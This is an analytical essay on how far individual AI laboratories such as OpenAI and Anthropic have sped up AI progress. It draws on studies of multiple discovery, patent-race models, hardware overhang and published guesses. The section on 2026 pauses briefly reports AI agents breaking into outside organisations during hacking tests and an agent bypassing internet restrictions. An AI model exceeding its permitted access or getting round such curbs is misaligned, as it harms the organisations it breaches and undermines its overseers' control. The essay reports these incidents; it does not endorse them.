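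Merton thought that individuals made a difference. He considered a genius equivalent to "a considerable array of other scientists of varying degrees of talent". On his view, removing a genius delays a discovery without preventing it. A speed effect is a change in when discoveries are made, so an organisation can have sped AI up even if every discovery is inevitable.

Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of researchers have turned their attention to the problem. People who say that language models were inevitable usually have good evidence for the knowledge and tools, since the papers were public and chips were improving. It is harder to show that enough researchers would have turned to the problem without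 OpenAI, because OpenAI may itself have drawn their attention to it.

Lists of multiple discoveries also can't show how common they are, because nobody made a matching list of the discoveries that had only one author. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects studies that tried to measure the rate:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If projects were on average half finished, about 2.5 per cent of them would meet this fate before they ended.
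- In structural biology, where a database records nearly all completed work before publication, several teams had independently studied 2.9 per cent of the proteins.
- American patent officials decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, from a period with about 6.3 million successful applications. Even if every dispute involved a true double invention, the rate is only 0.02 per cent.

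Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long a discovery would be delayed if its author gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 0.98²⁰ to 0.97²⁰, or 67 to 54 per cent. Most ordinary papers would therefore not be replaced for at least 20 years.

Important ideas attract more researchers. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one, and proteins with several discoverers led to papers with 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched over 40 million articles for multiple discoveries by finding papers that independently replaced the same earlier work in later citations. Their results support Merton's main claim that discoveries come from their historical context more than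 from individual genius. But the number of discoverers has a long tail, which doesn't fit Merton's model, where that number varies randomly around one average. The average rate of multiple discovery across science is therefore a poor estimate for any one idea in AI.

Clancy supposes that an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, which leaves a 12 per cent chance that nobody finds it within 20 years. Rediscovery is therefore likely eventually, but a comparison of AI laboratories also depends on how soon it happens. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of rediscovery takes more than six years to reach one half. Anyone who thinks that a rival would probably have had the same idea within six months is assuming an annual chance of about 75 per cent, because even odds in each half-year leave a 0.5² = 25 per cent chance that nobody has had it after a year. A rate that high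 is possible in a field as crowded as AI is now, but it is far above anything in these studies.

All these rates are also limited because once someone publishes a result, others usually stop looking for it, so we rarely see how long they would have taken. Wars and political divisions partly overcome this problem. During the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, scientists on the two sides gradually turned to different topics. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years asking colleagues about a problem he couldn't solve, though Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

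Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people work on them, so there may be nobody to take over. A participant in an online debate about AI laboratories made a similar point about Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT model. The participant doubted that someone else would have had the idea a month later if Radford had not pursued it. They said breakthroughs at these laboratories often came from a handful of people whose direction had been unpopular before it succeeded.

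### The argument about o1

Rivals in AI often catch up within months. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Google released an experimental model of the same kind in December. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and reported that it performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. In February, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also released models that could reason this way. The imitation lag, the time from a demonstration to a rival's version, was about three to five months.

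Many people would take this as proof that somebody else would have built o1 almost as soon. Another participant in the same online debate disagreed. They accepted that everyone had been thinking about the technique behind o1, which rewards a model for chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers, and that people were tinkering with relevant experiments. But in their view, it took OpenAI's "flashy proof-of-concept" before others put vast resources into it. (They were arguing about what would happen if several leading laboratories stopped at once, in which case even fewer people would be left to provide a demonstration.)

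To match o1, a rival has to decide that the technique deserves a large part of its budget and then build the model. OpenAI's release removed most of the doubt about the decision, so the imitation lag mainly shows how long the building took. If DeepSeek needed four months to build R1 once it knew that the technique worked, the lag would be four months whether it had been about to commit anyway or would otherwise have taken another year. Without the release, R1 would have arrived about four months after o1's actual release date in the first case and 16 months after it in the second.

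A short lag is therefore good evidence that rivals had the skill, staff and chips, but weak evidence that they would have used them unprompted. The lag is usually a minimum for the delay, since hearing about a success seldom makes anyone slower. But a laboratory close to the same result may lose interest once it can no longer be first, and then its lag is longer than the delay would have been.

Better evidence comes from what rivals were doing before the demonstration. The Claude that Anthropic held back in 2022 already existed when ChatGPT came out, so it shows that someone else could build a chatbot without ChatGPT's example. The nine models comparable to GPT-3 that Ben Cottier found are weaker evidence because they appeared after GPT-3. DeepSeek falls in between. In February 2024, seven months before the preview of o1, it published the training method it would later use for R1 and had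 already applied to mathematical problems. So DeepSeek was already working in the right direction, but we can't tell from this when it would have put far more resources into the method without o1's example.

The participant was right that imitation proves less than people think, but o1 is a fairly weak example of an irreplaceable idea. By 2024 several rich companies were looking for the next way to improve language models, and by the participant's own account many people had already thought of this one. When the first GPT model appeared in 2018, far fewer people expected anything from language models, so the replacement share for ideas was probably lower then. If so, using imitation lags from 2025 to estimate OpenAI's effect in its early years would make the company look too easy to replace.

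### Computing power, and America without railways

Computing power looks like the easiest input to replace, since the chips still exist if one customer disappears. Suppose Lab L bought 10,000 chips from a manufacturer that sells everything it can make. Without Lab L, other customers would have bought them. If 8,000 had gone to other laboratories that used them equally well, and 2,000 to companies that used them to recommend videos, the replacement share would be 0.8. The share is lower if the manufacturer expanded its factories because of Lab L's orders, since some of the chips would otherwise not have been made.

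Robert Fogel made the classic estimate of this kind in his 1964 work on American growth without railways. He compared the cost of sending farm produce by rail in 1890 with the cost of sending it by boat and wagon. The difference, which he called the social saving, was less than 3 per cent of that year's national product. He thought that a few more canals and better roads would have reduced it further.

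Fogel named the substitutes for railways and worked out what they would cost, a step that arguments about AI often neglect. But critics objected that he used boat freight rates from a world where trains carried much of the freight. If boats had needed to carry all of it, canals and harbours might have become crowded and prices might have risen. Critics also argued that comparing freight costs in 1890 left out how cheap transport had changed where people farmed and manufactured, and how large their factories could grow. Fogel answered in part that without railways, people would have moved their farms closer to water and shipped less, so assuming that they sent the same goods over the same routes should exaggerate the loss. His answer doesn't account for the factories that grew large only because railways gave them a bigger market.

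For AI, the objection about prices applies differently to what a laboratory buys and what it sells. If a laboratory disappears, there is one fewer buyer of chips, so its rivals can buy them more cheaply. But its customers have to go elsewhere, and the rivals may lack the data centres to serve them all, and may have to serve customers with chips they had planned to use for training. So the replacement share can be high for the computing power that a laboratory buys and lower for the services that it sells.

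### The dispute over Amazon's money

In September 2023, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. In an online discussion of the deal, one participant argued that without Anthropic, there would most likely have been no company that was indifferent to alignment and even remotely competitive with OpenAI, so Amazon would have had no outside company to invest in. The participant did not think it a coincidence that Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where they had been largely responsible for the success of the earlier GPT models.

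A second participant asked what would have held another company back and, if the problem was a lack of talented people, why a new company couldn't hire them from the leading laboratories. The first participant named xAI and Inflection as alternatives, but suggested that they might have got going only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had pushed the race "to fever pitch". The second thought it more likely that they would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. The first was not sure that they would have grown so quickly or attracted so much investment without Anthropic in the race.

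The second participant had been imagining a world in which Anthropic turned Amazon down, but then noticed that the argument about OpenAI's former staff concerned a world in which Anthropic never existed.

If Anthropic had turned Amazon down in 2023, Amazon could have approached xAI or Inflection, which both already existed, or spent more on the language models it was developing itself. It could less easily have backed OpenAI or DeepMind, because OpenAI had a close partnership with Microsoft and Google owned DeepMind, and Microsoft and Google both compete with Amazon in renting out computing power. Amazon could probably have put the money elsewhere, but few of the alternatives were as good. Anthropic would have had to look for another investor.

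The world in which nobody founds Anthropic is harder to judge. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, started Inflection with two others early in 2022, about a year after Anthropic and some months before ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore can't explain why Inflection began, though it may explain why investors gave the company $1.3 billion in the middle of 2023. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, and his long-standing quarrel with OpenAI didn't depend on Anthropic. The second participant's reply is more convincing for xAI than for Inflection. Nobody in the exchange gave direct evidence, such as a statement from a founder or investor, that Anthropic had prompted either company.

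A new company could evidently hire enough good people, although money didn't guarantee that it would keep them. xAI hired researchers from the leading laboratories and was competing with their best models within about two years. Inflection had plenty of money but lost Suleyman and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. xAI's success also took time, so even if Amazon's billions had gone to a similar company in 2023, it might have needed a year or two to do what Anthropic was already doing.

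The replacement share for money is the fraction that would still have gone into AI, multiplied by how productive it would have been there. In Lab L's case, the share of 0.9 could mean that all of the money goes to other teams, which achieve nine tenths as much with it. If instead only three quarters of it goes to other teams, and they achieve two thirds as much per dollar, the share is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, and the net effect of the money rises from 0.3 months to 1.5. People who say "Investors would have put their money into AI anyway" are making a claim only about the fraction, and they often forget to consider how productive the money would have been.

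If Anthropic did bring xAI and Inflection into the field, the replacement share could be negative, because removing Anthropic would also remove work that other companies did. Suppose Lab L's example prompted a second laboratory to open, and that laboratory's work outweighed everything others would have done to fill the gap, giving a share of −0.25. The net effect would then be 12 × (1 + 0.25) = 15 months, more than Lab L's gross effect of 12 months. The critics' argument about Anthropic does not require a negative share. Even if others would have filled part of the gap, every company that entered because of Anthropic lowers the share and increases Anthropic's effect on the speed of AI.

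## Estimating the speed effect in months

A laboratory can reach a result a year before anyone else and still bring the milestone forward by only a few weeks. The lead's effect on the milestone's date depends on what else was delaying the work, and then on how rivals and investors react to the news.

### What else the work was waiting for

In the invented example, Lab L discovers a technique in month 40 that somebody else would otherwise have discovered in month 52. But the technique needs chips that nobody can buy until month 49. With Lab L, work on the technique therefore starts in month 49, and without Lab L it starts in month 52. A lead of 12 months yields three:

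start of work = technique's date or chips' date, whichever is later

speed effect = 52 − 49 = 3 months

If the remaining work takes 71 months in both worlds, the milestone arrives in month 120, compared with month 123 under the dispersal baseline.

This estimate depends on when the chips arrive. If they had been on sale since month 38, the full 12-month lead would have remained. If they had arrived in month 55, both worlds would have started then, and discovering the technique early would have made no difference.

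The calculation also depends on the chips arriving on the same date in both worlds and on Lab L gaining nothing while it waits. If the manufacturer delivers in month 46 because it has heard about the technique, the effect is 52 − 46 = 6 months. If Lab L uses its nine-month wait to run small experiments that save two months of work later, the effect is 3 + 2 = 5 months.

A lead can also disappear later. Suppose the next stage needs a data centre that won't have electricity until month 80, regardless of what anyone discovers. Researchers would be ready to use it in month 75 with Lab L and in month 78 without it. Either way, the next stage starts in month 80, so the three-month lead is lost. A claim that an early result brought AGI forward therefore has to account for every later point at which the work might have had to wait, and nobody has a reliable list of those points for AGI.

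### Chips or ideas

The commenter who guessed that OpenAI had brought something like ChatGPT forward by 3 to 7 years described two extreme cases. In one, AGI's arrival depends only on the price of computing power, so OpenAI's discoveries give people GPT-3 and GPT-4 sooner but don't change when AGI arrives. In the other, it depends only on a series of ideas, so finding one idea early brings forward the ones after it. The commenter admitted that both cases were false, since more computing power can make up for fewer ideas and vice versa, but thought that our world was closer to the second. That was their main reason for thinking OpenAI had mostly done harm.

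If chips and ideas can replace each other, a head start may count for less than either extreme suggests. Suppose the milestone arrives once better techniques and more chips have together made training a thousand times more effective. Lab L's technique contributes to that gain, but both worlds have it from month 52. Both worlds therefore reach the milestone in the same month, unless the technique's early arrival helped somebody find the next technique or led somebody to buy more chips.

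The history of GPT-3 suggests that the bottleneck changes over time. In 2020 a demonstration could speed Google up because Google seems to have lacked conviction, not chips. A company that is already convinced and is waiting for its next data centre can't gain much from another demonstration.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is the gap between the computing power developers could use and the amount they do use. In both OpenAI's argument for an early start and Davidmanheim's quiet timeline, a large overhang would let latecomers scale up faster.

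Suppose that the milestone needs a training run 10,000 times as large as the first promising one. With Lab L, the first promising run takes place in month 60, and runs grow tenfold every 15 months. Without it, the first promising run comes in month 72, but cheaper chips let runs grow tenfold every 13 months:

- With Lab L: 60 + (4 × 15) = month 120
- Without Lab L: 72 + (4 × 13) = month 124

The 12-month head start has shrunk to four months. If the latecomers could grow their runs tenfold every 12 months, they would also arrive in month 120, and the only remaining effect of the head start would be a longer time to prepare.

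A former OpenAI employee recalled in an online discussion that this was a fairly common argument at the company in its early days. In hindsight, they thought the effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed all the direct work safety researchers would have done with the extra time if AI had progressed more slowly five years earlier. But they still thought speeding up had been a mistake, because it also gave the safety community less time to grow. And they suspected that people at OpenAI believed the argument partly because it suited them.

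In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) used a similar argument to defend his own work. He helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and critics said he had hastened dangerous AI by making AI more useful. He replied that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He would much rather the training run for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because scaling goes faster when it starts later and from lower spending. He thought such effects cancelled most of the potential benefit of holding RLHF back.

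*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this a dangerous argument and says it implies that researchers should extract as many capabilities as possible from existing systems. Christiano defended the narrower claim that avoiding one useful method would gain little. The broader advice would follow only if the overhang cancelled the whole delay or did harm of its own.

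A better objection is that there is an overhang only if manufacturers keep improving chips while AI developers aren't buying many. In a 2023 thread about the effect of the rationalist community (the people around LessWrong), one participant thought they would, because sales to gamers would have paid for nearly the same graphics cards without any AGI companies. This is plausible for the early 2010s, when researchers trained neural networks on cards made for games. It is much less plausible for the 2020s, when developers fill data centres with chips designed for AI, and their orders help to pay for the factories. Developers who started late would then have fewer chips available. More money also wouldn't remove every delay, since power lines take time to build, and engineers learn how to train a very large model partly by training a smaller one. The overhang argument is therefore more convincing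 for a delay in 2012 than for one today.

### How rivals react

A new laboratory also changes what the existing ones do. In 2023 an online commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had sped up AI by 3 to 5 months. The commenter thought that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer at the level of ChatGPT, and later of GPT-4, because nobody else had released anything comparable. Another participant agreed that Anthropic had sped up AI but thought the effect was small in a field with many players.

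Economists have studied this question with models of patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined a number of identical firms, n, competing for one prize. Each pays a sum x at the start, which buys it a chance h of succeeding in any given month. The first to succeed takes the whole prize, P. If a is the rivals' combined chance per month and r is the discount rate (how much less a firm values money it gets later), then:

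expected profit = P × h / (a + h + r) − x

average wait for the first success = 1 / (n × h)

In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more competitors, because it is less likely to win the prize. But the first success still comes sooner on average, because the extra firm's spending more than makes up for the other firms' cuts.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reformulation of the same model, changed how firms pay. Now x is what a firm spends per month until somebody wins, and F is a fixed cost at the start:

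expected profit = (P × h − x) / (a + h + r) − F

When a rival succeeds, the firm now stops spending as well as losing its chance to win. Heavy spending is therefore less risky, and each firm spends more when it has more competitors.

Suppose Lab L is alone and has a 1 in 60 chance of reaching the milestone each month, so the average wait is 60 months. Then an equal rival enters. If neither changes its spending, the wait falls to 30 months. If each cuts back, as Loury would predict, and its chance falls to 1 in 80, the wait is 40 months. If each spends more, as Lee and Wilde would predict, and its chance rises to 1 in 50, the wait is 25 months. The rival therefore brings the milestone forward by 20 months if the labs pay in advance, or by 35 months if they pay as they go. AI companies do both, since they commit to data centres years ahead and pay salaries every month.

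The number of firms already in the race matters even more. With ten firms, each with a 1 in 60 chance a month, the average wait is 6 months, and an eleventh firm reduces it only to about 5.5. The two people arguing about Anthropic were in effect disagreeing about how many firms were in the race. The critic counted almost nobody near the frontier besides OpenAI and Anthropic, while the other participant counted many. Loury's model gives the critic some further support, because in it a firm spends more when its rivals get stronger if its own chance of success is greater than their combined chances plus the discount rate. OpenAI may have been such a firm in early 2023.

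But the models' assumptions exaggerate the number of months saved. They treat each firm's luck as independent of the others', which is why a second firm can halve the wait. If both laboratories are waiting for the same chips, the second may hardly shorten it. As Doraszelski (2003) explains, the models also assume that what a firm has learned from past research makes no difference to its present efforts, so a laboratory with five years of experience is no closer to success than a new one. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that this is hardly a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. If past work does count, a follower that can't jump ahead will give up, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. A new competitor of that kind wouldn't shorten the wait. But AI companies have caught up with each other so often that followers have had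 good reason to keep competing.

The models don't settle which baseline to use, either. If the number of firms is fixed, removing one leaves one fewer, as in the vanishing baseline. Loury also considered free entry, in which firms keep joining as long as they can expect a profit. The prize and the costs then determine the number of firms, so if one founder stays out, another comes in and the date doesn't change, as in the replacement baseline.

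Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed this literature and concluded that no theoretical prediction about competition and innovation holds under all conditions. A monopolist with an old product to protect may gain less from a new one than a newcomer would, which could describe Google and its search engine in 2022. But where rivals can copy an invention freely, competition can reduce research, because each inventor has less to gain when there are more competitors. AI companies copy each other within months, so both arguments apply to them. Gilbert found little empirical evidence that monopoly promotes new products, and some that competition does. So it is reasonable to expect another laboratory to speed AI up, but the models can't be used to estimate by how many months.

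Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked what more competitors do to safety. In their model, each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind if another wins, to 1, where it minds as much as it would a disaster. If no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, each chooses:

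s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 1/2 with two teams and 4/5 with five. Adding a team also increases the danger when all the teams know each other's abilities. When each team knows only its own ability, adding a team can reduce the danger slightly if ability matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner is then more likely to be a team good enough not to cut corners.

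In this model, adding another team changes how carefully the winner works, so the model is relevant to the conduct effect. It contains no dates, so it doesn't show that new competitors speed AI up, although people sometimes cite it for that.

### The money ChatGPT brought in

Much of the argument about ChatGPT's effect on investment took place in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One commenter, Oliver, guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He gave RLHF most of the credit, arguing that no other laboratory had set it up since GPT-3 except Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

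Christiano replied that training on good examples of conversation would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He believed they would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it more reasonable to ask how many dollars had moved forward in time, and by how much.

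Oliver then explained his figure. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, and thought it might vary by half from year to year, with products accounting for half of the variation. He therefore attributed $50 to $125 billion to products, of which $10 billion was 8 to 20 per cent. Christiano hadn't realised that Oliver was defining investment so broadly, and said he would probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent in a total that large. He guessed that a lasting increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that a one-year increase would do so by less than a week. For the ChatGPT release as a whole, he guessed one to four weeks, while Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Oliver thought the new money was aimed at AGI much more directly than most AI investment, which made it three to five times as effective, and that there was a small chance of a far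 larger effect on the race.

Their dollar figures ended up fairly close, but their estimates in weeks still differed. The dollar figures were also guesses. Another commenter calculated that if four big companies each invested $50 billion, each would need to hire about 55,000 people, and thought a combined $50 billion was more likely. Ten billion dollars is 20 per cent of that total, four to ten times the percentage Christiano had used.

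The timing is easier to analyse. Suppose Lab L releases a chatbot in month 58, and without Lab L a rival would have released one in month 64. Either release sets off a boom in which AI progresses 1.25 times as fast as before. Lab L brings the boom forward by six months. During those months the field does 7.5 months' worth of work at the old speed instead of six, and the extra 1.5 months' worth would have taken 1.2 months at the new speed:

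speed effect = months by which the boom comes forward × (1 − 1 / increase in speed)

6 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 1.2 months

If the boom doubled the speed of progress, the effect would be three months. However large the increase, it could never exceed six.

The critic of Anthropic disagreed with this limit and thought that bringing a product forward by some number of months would bring AGI forward by at least that many months, because early investment and talent compound. Conjecture likewise warns that a small increase in progress now has large effects later, since progress is exponential. But exponential growth by itself preserves a lead in months without lengthening it. If capability doubles every year and Lab L adds 10 per cent, the extra capability is about a thousand times as large ten years later, but it is still a 10 per cent increase. The world with Lab L reaches every later level of capability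 12 × log₂(1.1), or about 1.7, months sooner. The lead grows only if Lab L also raises the rate of growth, for example by giving researchers an AI that helps them build the next one.

The other participant in that exchange made the same point without the mathematics. Something was almost certain to excite investors before AGI arrived, so exciting them three months sooner couldn't bring AGI forward by more than three months. The participant also thought the most important companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If investors responded to how good the best public AI was, GPT-4 would have impressed them just as much without ChatGPT.

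GPT-4 came out about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom on the same date without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT's speed effect is only 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75 months, even if the boom doubled the speed of progress. That is above Christiano's range and just below the bottom of Oliver's. The effect would be larger if GPT-4 would also have come later without ChatGPT, or if the boom was bigger because ChatGPT started it. Oliver could argue the second, since he worried most that ChatGPT had brought more organisations into the race. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing an estimate that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of launch.

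### What people have guessed

These guesses are history. Most date from 2022 and 2023, before anyone knew how much money would follow ChatGPT.

| Date | Author | What the comparison removes | Guess | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cottier | News of GPT-3 | DeepMind's and Google's scaling work came 6 months sooner (1 to 18) | Computing trends and interviews |
| 2023, in a footnote added later | Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI comes a few days sooner | "Wild" guess |
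| 2023 | Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | AGI comes 1 to 4 weeks sooner | Share of total investment, then judgement |
| 2023 | Oliver | The release of ChatGPT | AGI comes 8 to 16 weeks sooner | The same, with the new money counted 3 to 5 times |
| 2023 | Critic of Anthropic | Anthropic, over nine months | AI comes 3 to 5 months sooner | Judgement about OpenAI's release dates |
| 2023 | Commenter on OpenAI | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | Something like ChatGPT came 3 to 7 years sooner | "Eyeballing" |
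| 2023 | Greenblatt | Effective altruists working at OpenAI | AI comes 6 months to 3 years sooner | Judgement |
| 2023 | Participants in the thread on rationalists | The rationalist community's influence on AI companies | From under 4 years to about 5 years | Judgement |
| 2025 | Commenter on the quiet timeline | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | AI would be 6 to 12 months behind by 2025 | Judgement |

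Only Cottier used much data. The guesses range from days to years, mainly because the comparison worlds lack different things, from one researcher's work to a whole community, and because some guesses are about a chatbot and others about AGI.

Some of these estimates can be checked against each other. Christiano guessed that he had sped progress up by a few tenths of a per cent over about four years. Three tenths of a per cent of four years is a little over four days, so his "few days" is at least consistent. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed AI up. Conjecture objects that small accelerations quickly add up if every alignment researcher reasons this way, and four days each from a hundred people is more than a year. But adding the days up this way can count the same ones twice, as with Lab L's two founders.

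The guess of 3 to 5 months for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the figures for ChatGPT. The critic based it mostly on the idea that Anthropic had made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. If removing the release of ChatGPT would delay AGI by only one to four weeks, bringing that release forward a little can't account for months. Even on Oliver's figures, nearly all of the effect would have to come from GPT-4 or from other kinds of pressure.

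In the thread on rationalists, one participant put the speed-up at around five years in expectation. A second, whose argument relied on video games, assumed for the sake of argument that the community had given AGI research a ten-year head start. This participant still expected the world without the community to reach AGI less than four years after ours, because once chips were cheap enough, somebody would have tried a large model and then advanced very fast. A third gave a speed-up of more than ten years only about a 3 per cent chance, for much the same reason. The overhang shrinks the second participant's ten-year head start, as it did Lab L's, so the four-year estimate depends on the assumption that games would have paid for the chips.

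### The pauses of 2026

When a competitor drops out of a patent race, the remaining firms spend more in Loury's model, because they have a better chance of the prize, and less in Lee and Wilde's, because they are under less pressure. AI companies might react in one of these ways when a rival pauses, although both models compare races with different numbers of firms, and a temporary pause is a smaller change than a firm dropping out.

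In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

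Anthropic may have slowed down for its own reasons rather than because OpenAI did. The Anadolu Agency reported in July, in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models during misconfigured tests. Each company had reason to pause even if the other had carried on, and Anthropic's pause of several weeks, announced on 31 August, may have begun before OpenAI's announcement.

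Models released in September are also weak evidence of how fast anyone was training in August, because companies train a model well before they release it. Reuters reported the release of a new Anthropic model in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* on 22 September, and 9to5Google covered a new Google model in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* on 30 September. These releases do show that neither company had stopped launching models.

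The pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI could have used the idle chips for other work, and if something other than training was holding up its next model, two weeks without training would not have delayed it. Even a complete stop might have had little effect on when a milestone was reached. Suppose Lab L is one month ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops for two weeks, the milestone comes two weeks later. If it stops for three months and the rival doesn't react, the milestone comes only one month later, because the rival reaches it first. A two-week delay would also be far too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in when models appear.

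In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Press Trust of India reported, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, that the company would stop all other training of its most capable models, as well as testing them and running them with tools. This pause is a better test of how rivals react, because it covers more of OpenAI's work and followed an incident at OpenAI alone. Release dates from the first two weeks can't show that reaction. The useful evidence would be when Anthropic, Google and others started their next large training runs, how big those runs were, and whether they changed their plans after OpenAI's announcement.

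The chief executives' statements are weaker evidence. Before the September pause, Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress, and Altman agreed. But according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Altman's promise was to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. That would change conduct without necessarily slowing anybody's training. Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

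## Anthropic judged against each baseline

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and a former employee gave opposite judgements of the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defended the plan behind it, which was to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with what it would be "if we didn't exist". Shaya Zarkesh had quit about three months earlier, after nearly two years at Anthropic, partly because of lost confidence that the world was better off with the company in it (*A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, 2026). Both compared the actual world with one without Anthropic, but neither said what Amodei and his co-founders would have done in that world.

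Anthropic's founders could have stopped working on AI at the end of 2020, or stayed at OpenAI. Another company might have taken Anthropic's place, or the same people could have built the same company without worrying about risk. If these alternatives differ from real history only after the end of 2020, they all include what the founders had already done at OpenAI. Comparing Anthropic with them therefore leaves out that earlier work, which much of the case against the founders is about.

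### The record

Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and three other future founders of Anthropic (Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish) helped write OpenAI's January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its size, data and computing power. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei argued that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to go more gradually. Amodei hoped a lead would give OpenAI time to make the models safe, but in June 2020 the company began offering outside developers access to GPT-3.

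A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who calls the founders "moderate accelerationists", thinks this work did enormous damage and argues that no other company was prepared to train models on text at such a scale. Hao reports that an enlarged GPT-2 won over Bill Gates, the last holdout at Microsoft against a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, and that much of the money paid for GPT-3's computing power. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and credits Amodei's circle with removing most of the obstacles.

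That is a serious charge against the founders, though other leaders at OpenAI, including Altman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also wanted to scale up. But GPT-3 would still exist if the founders had never started Anthropic, so these years count neither for nor against the company. The critic's charge against Anthropic itself is that starting a competitor sped AI up so much that nothing the founders did later could make up for it.

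Hao reports a power struggle as well as the dispute over safety that Amodei describes, with the group objecting to how Altman had pushed through the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3. One of those who left told her they were "on a clock", because the scaling laws implied that the cost of competing would keep rising.

Anthropic's early statements were cautious. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), it said that it had used the first Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research, and had begun releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said that it generally didn't publish work on capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress. At least two early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not push the frontier. Some employees have since said that not pushing the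 frontier was a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment, and one recalled having no such impression before joining.

Whatever Amodei promised, the policy didn't last. In April 2023, the press reported on an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic said advanced the frontier, and later releases have often done the same. Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as desirable.

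Anthropic's record on safety policy is also mixed. After it introduced its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, other leading companies followed with their own versions. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level before releasing a model that needed the third, and then released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that rule, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

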